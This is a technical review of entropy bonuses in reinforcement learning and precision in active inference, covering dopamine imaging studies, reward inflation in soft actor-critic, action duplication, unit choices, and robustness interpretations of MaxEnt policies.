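Schwartenbeck and colleagues then compared two models of the choices. In one, participants minimised the divergence between likely and desired outcomes, which values both expected utility and the entropy of the final outcome. In the other, they maximised expected utility alone. A Bayesian comparison gave a probability above 0.99 that the first model was more common in the population. The first model explained more of the variation in choices for 21 of 24 people, but the overall improvement was small, from 78% to 81%. Fits to individuals explained between 14% and 98% of the variation.

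This comparison tests the entropy term, but a taste for gambling could produce the same result. Accepting an offer has a certain outcome and waiting does not, so an entropy bonus makes waiting more attractive. A utility function that rises faster than the amount of money would too. The study's utility model was linear in money, apart from a constant, so it could not represent a taste for gambling.

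For the imaging analysis, the researchers computed each participant's expected precision in every round and found that it correlated with activity in the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. These two midbrain regions together contain about 90% of the neurons that send dopamine to other regions. When the researchers added expected value and the current offer to the analysis, precision still predicted activity in the ventral tegmental area (p = 0.035), but its effect in the substantia nigra was not quite significant (p = 0.070). Neither value nor reward had a significant effect in the midbrain after correction for multiple comparisons.

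fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen and can't measure dopamine itself. Activity also followed precision in visual, parietal and frontal areas, among others. Schwartenbeck and colleagues expected this, because a signal about confidence should reach many regions, but it makes the midbrain result less distinctive. Changes in precision from one round to the next, which the theory compares to bursts of dopamine, had no effect that survived correction.

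The paper also claims that inferring precision removes the need for an arbitrary temperature parameter. Inferring precision does let confidence vary within a game, but the researchers had to fit a separate prior precision for each person, so the model still has a free parameter, now in the prior instead of the temperature itself.

### Simulated dopamine

*Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, 2015) uses simulated agents to address a puzzle about dopamine's role in learning. Animals with very little dopamine can often still learn which actions bring rewards, although they perform badly, which is hard to explain if dopamine is the signal that drives learning. Yet stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to make an animal prefer an action, which is hard to explain if dopamine only affects performance.

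In the simulated task, an agent sees one of two cues, makes one of two responses, waits, and then wins or doesn't. Over 128 trials it learns which responses win. Before learning, its estimated precision jumps when it wins. After learning, the estimate jumps when the promising cue appears and changes little when the expected win arrives. Dopamine neurons show the same pattern, which is the main evidence for the prediction-error theory.

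To imitate a loss of dopamine, FitzGerald and colleagues fixed κ at 0.1, which made the agent choose almost at random and appear to learn nothing. When they let it infer κ again after 32 trials, it quickly performed about as well as an agent that had never been impaired. It had been learning all along, because the rules for updating its model of the task don't contain κ.

To imitate stimulation, they fixed κ at 16 when the outcome appeared. The agent then concluded that it had won on trials it hadn't won, because a win best explained such high confidence. In a second simulation, one response never won but always came with stimulation, and the other won half the time. The agent came to prefer the response that never won. Its preference distribution hadn't changed, and it chose badly because it had learned something false about the world.

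The simulations show that the precision hypothesis can account for both findings, but they included no human or animal data, so they can't show that brains work this way. FitzGerald and colleagues list several findings the model fails to explain. Dopamine affects how hard an animal will work for a reward and how vigorously it responds. Dopamine is also more closely tied to acting than to holding back, while the model treats doing nothing as just another action. Inhibiting dopamine neurons can also teach an animal to avoid something, which the model doesn't reproduce.

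### Precision, reward and feeling

Precision and expected reward are difficult to separate because the model links them. In the earlier update rule, 1/κ̂ rises linearly with the expected G, so information that raises expected reward normally raises precision too. *The phantastic organ* (2026), a review that supports the precision account, accepts that this account and the prediction-error account make the same predictions in some circumstances.

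The review proposes testing how dopamine responds to information that helps someone choose but brings no reward. If dopamine reflects policy precision, such information should produce a similar dopamine response. In the geocaching study, for example, the simulated agent's precision changed when it took the first step of one route and so ruled out another that would have reached the target just as quickly. Finding this response in real brains would be evidence against the theory that dopamine signals only prediction errors about external rewards. It would be weaker evidence against a theory in which information is itself rewarding.

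Casper Hesp and colleagues interpret policy precision in terms of valence, which is how good or bad a feeling is. In their interpretation, an agent feels good when it grows more confident in its plans. *Consciousness in active inference* (2021) gives precision a similar role, and uses the term "subjective valuation" for an agent's estimate of how precise its model of its own actions is.

*Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) instead defines valence as the rate at which free energy is falling. Free energy measures how badly the agent's sensations fit its expectations, so valence is negative when sensations increasingly violate those expectations. The two definitions can conflict when an unexpected windfall raises the agent's confidence in its current plan but violates its expectations.

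## What do agents do to collect an entropy bonus?

An agent with an entropy bonus gets extra reward from every step at which it can act randomly. In experiments, such agents have delayed finishing their tasks, steered towards states where every action was equally bad, and drifted in whichever direction appeared most often on their list of actions. On other tasks, the bonus helped agents find better solutions or cope with unfamiliar situations. The size of the bonus also depends on how the designer describes the available actions, even if the task stays the same.

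### Putting off the end of a task

Many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, and the agent collects nothing afterwards. If the entropy bonus is larger than the penalty for a step, the agent gains from every extra step. Yu and colleagues call this reward inflation and demonstrate it on a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and moves one node left or right at each step. It loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. An agent that maximizes only reward moves right four times.

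The agent acts by picking a number between −1 and 1. It moves right if the number is 0.8 or higher and left otherwise. Picking uniformly has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so at α = 0.2 the agent earns a bonus of 0.14 per step, or 0.09 after the penalty. To be sure of moving right, it has to pick from 0.8 to 1, a range of width 0.2, where the entropy is at most ln 0.2 = −1.61 nats and the bonus is at most −0.32. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, collecting 0.09 per step forever gives a return of about 8.9, while going straight to the end gives less than −1. An agent that picks uniformly takes 9,220 steps on average to reach the end.

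With α fixed at 0.2, soft actor-critic (SAC) made hardly any progress in nine training runs, and its value estimates kept rising. When α adjusted automatically, SAC eventually succeeded every time but learned more slowly, because finishing becomes attractive only once the bonus has fallen far enough. Two modified versions learned well with α fixed. SACLite drops the entropy reward and keeps only the one-step regularisation described in earlier sections. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so the bonus averages zero.

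Yu and colleagues then changed the task so that the episode continued after the agent reached the last node. All three versions now did equally well. This supports their explanation, since a constant bonus per step can't change which policy is best unless the agent controls the number of steps.

The same thing happened on a more realistic task, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns up to 300 for walking to the end of a course. If it falls, it loses 100 and the episode ends. Yu and colleagues found that one SAC agent, still struggling after 2 million training steps, was doing the splits on the ground without moving forward. This kept it from falling, so it could collect entropy bonuses until the episode reached its limit of 1,600 steps. Spread over 1,600 steps, the full reward for walking is only 0.19 per step. The behaviour began after about 1 million training steps, and the bonuses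 faded at about 1.2 million as α fell, but the robot took much longer to unlearn the splits.

### Removing or centring the entropy reward

Yu and colleagues compared the three versions on 26 standard tasks, again with nine runs each. α started at 1 and adjusted automatically.

| Tasks | SAC compared with SACLite | SACZero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 robot-arm tasks | Much worse at pushing and at picking and placing | Matched SACLite at pushing, worse at sliding and at picking and placing |
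| 4 two-dimensional tasks (two walking courses, landing, car racing) | Worse at walking | Better than SAC on the easier walking course, worse than SACLite on the harder one |
| 4 MuJoCo locomotion tasks | No clear overall difference | Better than SAC on one task |
| 8 DeepMind Control tasks | Much worse on three, almost the same on five | No better than SAC |
| 6 navigation tasks with a safety limit | Slower on four; on the other two, less successful and still over the safety limit at the end | About the same as SACLite |

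The robot-arm tasks have no early ending, so an incentive to prolong the episode can't explain SAC's failures there. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes. The first is that the average bonus changes as α adjusts, so the critic's target keeps changing. Subtracting the average fixes this. The second is that the bonus changes the value of some states relative to others, which subtracting the average does not fix. The changing target seems to explain the navigation results, where SACZero, which subtracts the average, did as well as SACLite. On the DeepMind Control tasks SACZero did no better than SAC, so the distorted values are the more likely cause there.

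Randomness in the current choice can still help without an entropy reward. On the harder walking course, SACLite did better when α started at 1 than at 0.1, which made its choices more random early in training. SACLite also coped about as well as SAC with an obstacle that appeared only after training, with an average return of 9.68 against SAC's 9.46.

### A state where every action fails

An entropy reward can mislead an agent even when every episode has the same length. In the toy task from *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, the agent picks two numbers in turn, each between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent gets a reward of 1 if its second number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it gets −1 whatever number it picks.

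With continuous actions, the soft value is α times the log of an integral over actions instead of a sum. At α = 1 this gives

V(good) = ln(0.2 exp(1) + 1.8 exp(−20)) = −0.609

V(bad) = ln(2 exp(−1)) = −0.307

In the good state, the agent almost always earns the reward of 1 but must keep to a narrow range of actions, with an entropy of −1.61 nats. In the bad state, it earns −1 but can take any action, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. After discounting by 0.99, the first choice is worth −0.603 if it leads to the good state and −0.304 if it leads to the bad one, so the agent prefers the bad state. It gives up 2 units of reward for an extra 2.30 (ln 10) nats of entropy. The preference reverses when α is below about 0.87 (2/2.30).

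The exact MaxEnt policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time and earns −0.15 on average. In practice, SAC went there almost every time. Its policies can have only one peak, and the peak it learned in the good state was narrower than necessary. This lowered the estimated value of heading for the good state from −0.60 to −1.70. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which had no entropy bonus in this experiment, learned to choose the good state.

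The paper generalises the example in a theorem. Given any task with continuous actions, one can choose any state and any distribution over the actions there, then extend the task so that this distribution becomes the MaxEnt-optimal policy at that state. The extension does not change the optimal policy at any other original state.

The proof inserts an intermediate state before each state the agent could reach next. In the intermediate state, one range of actions leads on to the original next state and another range ends the episode. If the two ranges have widths w₁ and w₂ and their actions have values Q₁ and Q₂, the intermediate state has a soft value of

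α ln(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α))

You can make this any number by choosing the widths and the reward for ending the episode, and so make any action at the original state look good or bad. As long as continuing is better than ending the episode, a small adjustment to the rewards makes up for the extra step and preserves the policy that maximises reward alone. Extending every state in this way produces a task where the MaxEnt-optimal policy is as bad as the worst policy in the original task, while the best policy earns as much as before.

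The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. The construction also requires freely choosing the width of each range of actions, which depends partly on how a designer writes the task down.

### Precise control and risky exploration

To see whether the problem arises in practice, the researchers compared SAC and PPO on six control tasks, with five runs each. PPO did better on three tasks that demand precise control: driving a vehicle along a curved track at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting the speed of each rotor, and coordinating the eight joints of a four-legged robot. SAC learned well on a simplified quadrotor but always failed on the realistic one. These runs used an α of 0.2. Adjusting α automatically improved SAC on some of the three tasks, but SAC still did not overtake PPO.

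SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison can't identify the cause. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* therefore adds a second critic, trained on the same data as SAC's but without the entropy reward. At one moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, SAC's own critic assigned higher values to steering left and driving on, while the second critic assigned higher values to braking and steering back, as the PPO agent did.

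The researchers then had SAC use the second critic wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. The modified agent brought the vehicle back on track and lifted the quadrotor towards its path. This is the best evidence that the entropy reward caused the original failures. The method isn't a practical remedy, because it has to compare the critics across the whole range of actions, which is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

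SAC clearly beat PPO on the other three tasks. In one, a wall stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns reward for getting closer, gains 500 for reaching the goal and loses 200 for hitting the wall. PPO got stuck in front of the wall, where its moves looked better than average, and its policy became too narrow to find the way round. SAC kept trying a wider range of moves and got past the wall.

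On a one-legged hopping robot trained with SAC, the entropy reward led the robot to lean forward. The critic without entropy gave this pose a lower value than more stable poses at that stage of training, but leaning forward eventually led to higher returns. SAC also learned to balance a two-link arm upright more steadily than PPO, which got stuck in a poor solution.

SAC's critic overrated both the hopping robot's lean and the vehicle's driving on at the edge of the track. The robot can learn from leaning too far and improve, but the vehicle ends up in a region where nearly every action is about equally poor, so the entropy reward keeps making that region look attractive.

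### Discounting entropy separately

A designer can limit how far ahead the agent counts entropy without also limiting how far ahead it counts reward. In *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, Choe and Kim use separate critics for reward and entropy and give entropy its own discount factor, γ_H. The agent combines the critics' estimates to judge whether an action was better than average.

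In the first example, an agent has to cross an empty grid in as few steps as possible, and the shortest route takes 10. The table shows the average number of steps after training. The first method adds the entropy bonus to the reward. All three methods use a discount factor of 0.99.

| Temperature α | Bonus added to reward | Separate critics, γ_H = 0.99 | Separate critics, γ_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
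| 0.002 | 10.03 | 10.15 | 10.07 |
| 0.003 | 147.58 | 10.85 | 10.65 |
| 0.004 | 205.59 | 252.20 | 11.84 |

Separating the critics helps at α = 0.003 but not at 0.004, where the agent wanders even longer than with the simple method. Lowering the discount factor γ_H from 0.99 to 0.9 prevents the wandering. The wandering agents collected about 1.9 nats per step. At α = 0.004, collecting that much forever is worth 0.76 with γ_H = 0.99 but only 0.076 with γ_H = 0.9.

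With γ_H = 0.9 and α = 0.003, the agent varies its paths a good deal, yet they take less than one step more than the shortest route. Their entropy is 7.04 nats, the same as choosing evenly among about 1,140 routes.

Choe and Kim also provide some of the strongest evidence in favour of an entropy reward. They compared their method with PPO using one-step entropy regularisation on Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which the agent trains on 200 levels and then plays levels it hasn't seen. Over ten runs, the average normalised score on unseen levels was 0.54 with the entropy reward and 0.42 without it. The score more than doubled in Plunder, from 4.16 to 9.00, and rose by 60% in Dodgeball and 55% in BigFish. Choe and Kim used Dodgeball, BigFish and one other game to tune their settings, so the gains in those two may be somewhat inflated. The method helped in most of the other games but made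 little difference in Chaser.

Agents with a higher temperature did no better, and sometimes worse, on the training levels, but they did better on new ones. The extra randomness seems to have made them less dependent on the training levels. A version of SAC for discrete actions scored only 0.11. It did reasonably well only in games where surviving longer also brings more reward, as reward inflation would predict.

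On DoorKey, a grid task where rewards are hard to find, the new method succeeded in all ten runs, while PPO succeeded in three. The temperature was only 0.00001, so the agent can't have been giving up much reward for randomness. Until an agent first reaches the goal, it has no reward to compare, so even a tiny bonus can influence which way it goes. Choe and Kim suggest that their entropy critic underestimates the entropy of familiar paths and so pushes the agent towards new ones. Both methods were very sensitive to their other settings.

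These results qualify Yu and colleagues' advice to drop the entropy reward. The best Procgen agents used γ_H = 0.8, so they counted entropy over roughly the next five steps. On four simulated robots that had to keep moving, separate critics matched or modestly beat ordinary regularisation.

### Listing an action twice

Suppose an agent has one button for going left and one for going right, and the two directions are equally good. A MaxEnt agent presses each button half the time. If the designer adds a second button for going right, the agent presses all three equally often, so it goes right two-thirds of the time.

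In general, n copies of an action with value Q contribute n exp(Q/α) to the total in the softmax, and

n exp(Q/α) = exp((Q + α ln n)/α)

so listing an action n times adds α ln n to its appeal. This can outweigh a real difference in reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 at α = 1, listing the worse action three times lowers the probability of the better one from 73% to 48%. At α = 0.1, the worse action would need more than 22,026 copies to become the more likely choice. An agent that maximises reward alone is unaffected by copies at any scale of reward.

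Large sets of bad actions have the same effect even if they aren't exact copies. Shen uses this to explain why ordinary entropy bonuses bring minimal gains in language models.

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) tested duplicated actions in a grid of four rooms. The agent starts at the bottom right and earns 1 for reaching the top left within 100 steps. Its action list contains up, down and left once each and right n times. With 35 copies of right, an agent that picks evenly from the list moves right 92% of the time. As n grew, SAC stayed close to its starting point and failed to reach the goal. This is partly an exploration problem, because an agent that has never reached the goal has received no reward that could outweigh the entropy bonus for picking evenly from the list.

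Removing the entropy reward from future values, as SACLite does, would not solve this problem, because extra copies change the current choice directly and so also affect one-step regularisation.

### Counting paths

An entropy reward also counts the randomness of an agent's later choices. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) describes an agent that can go directly to the end or pass through a middle state, with the same reward for both routes. The middle state has n actions, all of which lead to the end. The entropy bonus makes this state worth α ln n, so the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1) at any temperature α. With nine actions in the middle state, that is 10%. The agent is equally likely to take each of the n + 1 paths, although n of them differ only in the action chosen in the middle state. With one-step regularisation,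 which ignores the entropy of later choices, it would take the direct route half the time.

Loops make the effect stronger. Suppose every action has a reward of r, which is negative. One action leaves the state and n others return to it. Without discounting, the agent leaves at each step with probability

1 − n exp(r/α)

If each action has a reward of −1 and α = 1, an agent with two loops leaves with probability 0.264 and takes 3.8 steps on average. Adding a third loop, which does nothing useful, raises n exp(r/α) to 1.10, and the formula gives a negative probability. The value of staying is then infinite, so the agent has no reason to leave.

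Mohammadpour and colleagues found the same threshold in a larger task. An agent moves from one corner of an n-dimensional grid to the opposite one. It can go forwards or backwards in each dimension, so it has 2n actions. The penalty was 1 per step and the temperature α was 0.4, whatever the number of dimensions. The time to finish became very large above six dimensions. The largest possible entropy bonus per step, 0.4 ln(2n), is 0.99 with six dimensions and 1.06 with seven, so it first exceeds the penalty at seven.

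### Changing the units

With continuous actions, the designer's choice of units has a similar effect. Choosing units that make the action values c times as large adds ln c nats of entropy per dimension, so at a fixed temperature α, an agent with d action dimensions collects an extra αd ln c at every step.

Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of a robot whose acceleration is written in feet per minute squared instead of metres per second squared. One metre per second squared is about 11,811 feet per minute squared, so the change adds 9.4 nats per dimension to the policy's entropy. At α = 0.2, the robot receives nearly 1.9 more units of reward per dimension at each step for the same behaviour.

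The units make no difference in a task of fixed length, but they can reverse the agent's behaviour if it can influence the length of an episode. On the five-node chain, suppose the actions range from −0.1 to 0.1 instead of −1 to 1, with the top tenth of the range still meaning right. A uniform choice now has an entropy of −1.61 nats, so each step of wandering adds a bonus of −0.32 to the existing penalty of 0.05. Wandering forever is worth about −37 and going straight to the end about −3, so the agent goes straight to the end. Yu and colleagues point out that the same effect can make an agent end an episode when it ought to stay alive.

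The choice of units can also make an entropy target unreachable. If an action ranges from −0.005 to 0.005, its entropy can't exceed ln 0.01, or −4.6 nats. (Mohammadpour and colleagues give −2, which is the base-10 logarithm.) SAC's usual target of −1 per dimension is then too high to meet, so α rises without limit.

### Choosing what counts as random

One repair is to replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a base distribution b over actions. The agent maximises reward minus α KL(π‖b), and the soft value becomes

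V(s) = α ln Σ_a b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

When b is uniform over n actions, this penalty differs from an entropy bonus by the constant α ln n. The constant doesn't affect a single choice, but it matters in longer tasks because n can vary between states. Under the penalty, a state where n actions all have value Q has value Q instead of Q + α ln n. The agent takes the direct route past the middle state half the time. With three loops that each give a reward of −1, it leaves with probability 0.72 per step. The penalty can never be negative, so the agent can't collect a bonus by prolonging an episode.

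Changing units has no effect either, as long as b changes with them, because the KL divergence depends only on the ratio of π to b. But the designer still has to choose b. Suppose a motor's torque can range from 1 to 100. A uniform distribution over torque gives a 9% chance of a torque below 10, while a uniform distribution over its logarithm gives 50%. The agent's behaviour would depend on which of these distributions it was penalised for departing from.

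The same question arises with duplicated buttons. If b is uniform over the three buttons, the agent still goes right two-thirds of the time. To restore an even split, the designer has to give the left button a weight of one half and each right button a weight of one quarter. This requires knowing that the two right buttons do the same thing.

Mohammadpour and colleagues propose a different fix, dividing the temperature in each state by the log of the number of actions there. The largest possible bonus is then the same in every state with more than one action. In their example with a middle state, the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/3 for any n above one. It still prefers to have a choice, but adding more options no longer strengthens that preference. On the DeepMind Control tasks, at a fixed temperature of 0.25, rescaling did not reduce rewards and often increased them.

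Baram and colleagues look at the effects of actions instead of their labels. They start from the entropy of the next state, which has two parts. One is noise in the environment, which the agent can't control, and they leave it out. The other is the mutual information between the action and the next state, which measures how much the next state reveals about the action. The bonus for taking action a and reaching state s′ is

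α ln(q(a|s, s′)/π(a|s))

where q is the probability that the agent took a, given the states before and after. The agent learns q from experience by guessing which action it took.

Suppose the agent presses the three buttons equally often. When it goes right, either of two buttons is equally likely to have been pressed, so each right button earns ln(0.5/0.333), or 0.41 nats. Only one button moves it left, so that button earns ln(1/0.333), or 1.10 nats. The agent therefore presses left more often until it goes each way half the time. In the four-room test, an agent with this bonus reached the goal despite the extra copies of the right action. On simulated robots, it did significantly better than SAC when rewards were rare and about the same when they were frequent.

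| Method | Probability of going right, with two right buttons and one left | Probability of the direct route, with nine actions in the middle state |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 2/3 | 1/10 |
| Temperature divided by ln n | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| KL to a uniform base over buttons | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| KL to a base that splits weight between copies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mutual information | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With mutual information, the designer has to decide which next states count as the same. If the state includes a record of which button the agent pressed, the two right buttons lead to different states and going right regains its advantage. With continuous states, two almost identical pushes leave an object in slightly different places, so nearly every action has a distinct effect. One of the algorithms that Baram and colleagues propose treats two actions as one if they are similar enough, based on a threshold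 that the designer has to set.

The toy task with rewards of 1, −20 and −1 shows how much depends on this decision. A KL penalty with a uniform base lowers the values of both states by the same amount, because they have the same range of actions. The good state is then worth −1.30 and the bad state −1, so the agent still prefers the bad state. With mutual information, the agent gets no bonus in the bad state, because every action there leads to the same ending. It then chooses the good state 88% of the time. But if the designer distinguishes eight kinds of failure and the agent can choose among them, the bad state is worth −1 + ln 8, or 1.08, and the agent prefers it again.

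## Can the preference for randomness be explained as a means to something else?

An agent usually gives up some reward to collect an entropy bonus, so a designer needs a reason to offer the bonus. Randomness could protect the agent against a mistaken reward function, save it the effort of deciding carefully, or help it learn. The meaning of the temperature α depends on which explanation is used, and so does whether the agent should stay random after training.

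### An adversary who alters the rewards

Suppose an agent chooses once among n actions with a policy π. An adversary sees the policy and then subtracts Δ(a) from the reward of each action a, where a negative Δ raises the reward. The adversary has to respect the limit

(1/n) Σ_a exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

Let q(a) = exp(Δ(a)/α)/n. The limit says that the q(a) add up to at most 1. The most harmful adversary uses the whole allowance, so q is a probability distribution. Writing u for the uniform distribution, the agent's expected loss is

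Σ_a π(a)Δ(a) = α KL(π‖u) − α KL(π‖q)

The loss is greatest when q equals π. It is then α KL(π‖u), which equals α ln n − αH(π), so the worst-case expected reward is

E_π[r] + αH(π) − α ln n

The constant α ln n doesn't affect the choice of policy. An agent that maximises its worst-case reward therefore follows the MaxEnt policy. On this account, α measures how much the adversary can change the rewards.

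The table applies this to rewards of 1 and 0 at α = 1.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from an even choice (nats) | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Better action 73.1% of the time (MaxEnt) | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Even choice | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Against the MaxEnt policy, the worst alteration lowers the better reward from 1 to 0.620 and raises the other from 0 to 0.620, so the agent is indifferent between the two actions. This holds in general, because the worst alteration is Δ(a) = α ln(nπ(a)), and subtracting it from r(a) leaves the same number for every action. If the altered rewards were certain to stay at 0.620, the agent could choose either action every time and lose nothing. It randomises because the adversary would alter the rewards differently against a more predictable policy, much as an opponent in rock-paper-scissors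 would exploit a predictable player.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee described this game for a single choice in 2014. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended it to longer tasks. In these tasks, the worst alteration in each state equals the advantage of an action, which is the action's value minus the value of the state. Their example is a grid where the agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving onto it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The agent hedges against large changes of this kind at a high temperature, but barely departs from the best route at a low one. These results are calculated from the theory, so they don't test whether real mistakes in a reward function look like this.

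Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, stated the game without the constant α ln n. With rewards of 2 and 1 at α = 1, their worst alteration raises both rewards to 2.313. Brekelmans and colleagues object that such an agent is robust only to increases in reward. Leaving out the constant also reverses the apparent effect of temperature. Eysenbach and Levine later calculated that a higher α shrinks the set of allowed alterations, but it enlarges the set when the constant is included. A larger set weakens the guarantee, so for rewards of 1 and 0, the best worst-case reward falls from 0.931 at α = 0.1 to 0.620 at α = 1 and 0.512 at α = 10.

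### Which mistakes the hedge covers

A designer can't choose which mistakes to protect against, because α and the number of actions determine the whole set. With two actions and α = 1, the adversary can't lower the better reward by 0.5 and leave the other unchanged, since (exp(0.5) + 1)/2 is greater than 1. This rules out protection against one of the simplest mistakes, overestimating the reward of a single action by that amount. The restriction matters less when there are many actions. With 100 actions and the same α, the adversary can lower one reward by 1 if it raises each of the others by 0.018. For any number n of actions, the adversary can't lower any reward by more than α ln n, and it can't lower all of them at once.

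Many realistic worries about reward don't justify randomness. If each action's reward could lie anywhere in its own range, independently of the others, the worst case is the bottom of every range, so the agent should always choose the action with the highest minimum. Randomising helps only when the changes in reward that hurt one action tend to favour another.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general result for any concave objective, including objectives with entropy bonuses and some methods for imitating an expert. The optimal policy for such an objective also maximises ordinary expected reward under the adversary's worst-case reward function. They find this striking because it connects the bonus to standard utility theory. The connection is weak for entropy bonuses, though, because a step in their proof shows that all policies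 have the same expected reward under this worst-case reward function, so every policy is optimal for it.

Husain and colleagues also ran experiments with reward errors that don't come from the theory. In a pendulum task, they trained soft actor-critic after adding about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made poor positions look better than they were. They measured performance on the true reward over 1,000 episodes. Some entropy did better than none, but α = 1 did worse. On a simulated cheetah, with about 3 added to every reward of zero or less, a moderate bonus again helped and α = 2.5 hurt. These results are evidence that randomness can help when rewards are wrong, but they can't show that hedging was the reason, because an entropy bonus may also have made training easier.

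### Obstacles and shifted targets

An agent may also meet a world that behaves differently from the one it trained in. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a guarantee for changed dynamics, but only if the agent trains on a different, pessimistic reward. For a task with T steps and positive rewards r, the pessimistic reward is

(1/T) ln r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

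where the second term is the entropy of the next state. The MaxEnt objective with this reward gives a lower bound on the worst-case return under r, over a set of dynamics whose size grows with the policy's entropy. Taking the logarithm makes the unit of r arbitrary again, since multiplying r by c adds the constant (ln c)/T to each step. Adding a constant to r, however, now changes the policy.

Maximising a lower bound can still produce a bad policy. Suppose every step of a 100-step task offers the same choice between rewards of 10 and 1, whatever the state, so changed dynamics can't hurt the agent. The pessimistic rewards differ by only (ln 10)/100, or 0.023, so at α = 1 the agent takes the better action 50.6% of the time and earns about 5.6 per step instead of 10.

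The robot experiments support the hedge better than the theorem does. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents to push a puck to a goal with a robot arm, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained without a meaningful entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The MaxEnt agent used many routes, and some of them still worked. When they instead moved the puck partway through an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large displacements.

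In another task, the robot had to insert a peg in a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most harmful place to move the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the MaxEnt agent still succeeded, and beyond 2 cm neither did. On tasks where a robot's mass changed, MaxEnt with a large coefficient did about as well as or better than two methods designed for robustness.

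In a navigation task, adding the same noise everywhere was a poor substitute for MaxEnt training. The MaxEnt agent moved precisely near a penalized region and more randomly afterwards, so it often got around a new obstacle. An ordinary agent with added noise could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalized region. Eysenbach and Levine appear to have used ordinary rewards in these experiments, so their theorem doesn't directly explain the results.

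Their test of altered rewards is less informative. They scored each agent on the worst-case reward from their theory, r − ln π at α = 1. The expected sum of this reward is exactly the MaxEnt objective, so a MaxEnt agent should do well on it by construction.

Eysenbach and Levine also prove that for any set of reward functions, there is a reward whose MaxEnt policy is the best robust policy for the whole set. The proof takes the best robust policy π* and sets the reward to ln π*. At α = 1, the softmax of this reward is π*. The same construction works for any policy that gives every action some probability, including a very bad one, so the theorem doesn't show that MaxEnt is specially linked to robustness. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that finding this "magical reward function" requires solving the robust problem first.

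They also suggest an approximate method that doesn't need the answer in advance. It searches for a reward whose set of allowed alterations contains all the reward functions the designer is worried about. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, the method averaged 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing evenly among the actions. A designer can therefore hedge against particular reward functions, but has to change the reward to do so.

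If hedging is the reason for the entropy bonus, the agent should stay random after training, when it faces the mistakes and obstacles it was preparing for. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, removing the randomness cuts the worst-case reward from 0.620 to 0.307. Researchers who use the mean action of a trained policy, as Haarnoja and colleagues did in their tests of soft actor-critic, give up this protection. Hedging also requires that random departures from the best action do little harm. For the fast vehicle in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025), nearly every departure from the right action was dangerous.

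### Searching for an unknown goal

Randomness can be useful without an adversary if the agent doesn't know what its goal is. In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent that must produce one particular sequence of actions. It has a probability p for each candidate and keeps trying, with the same policy, until it succeeds. If the policy produces candidate i with probability π(i), the expected number of attempts is

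Σ_i p(i)/π(i)

The best policy makes π(i) proportional to the square root of p(i). This is the MaxEnt policy for a reward of ½ ln p at α = 1, or for a reward of ln p at α = 2. The temperature is fixed, and the agent's uncertainty is entirely in p.

Suppose a biscuit is in one of two jars, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Under the square-root rule, you open the likelier jar 75% of the time and find the biscuit in 1.6 attempts on average. Opening the jars in proportion to their probabilities takes 2 attempts on average, and if you always open the likelier jar, you never find a biscuit that is in the other one. Eysenbach and Levine motivate their paper with probability matching in people and animals, but their rule gives a 75–25 split here, whereas probability matching would give 90–10.

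Randomising helps only if the agent forgets its earlier attempts. An agent that remembers which jar it has opened tries the likelier one first and then the other, which takes only 1.1 attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a doctor trying treatments until the patient recovers, but a doctor who keeps notes wouldn't prescribe a failed drug again. The explanation fits better when attempts are independent. For example, a language model may answer the same question many times without access to its other answers, while a program checks each one. Randomness then stays useful after training.

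For tasks with several steps, Eysenbach and Levine prove that a suitable reward function exists if some policy can produce trajectories in the required proportions. They don't say how to find it, and they accept that this is an obvious criticism. In their numerical test on problems with five actions, MaxEnt reached the policy with the fewest expected attempts, but they had supplied ½ ln p as the reward.

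### Paying to decide

An agent might also act randomly because choosing well takes effort. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) separates this idea from active inference, although both use formulas that combine an expected value with an entropy. Economists have used the same trade-off to describe people with limited resources for making decisions and people who don't fully trust their models.

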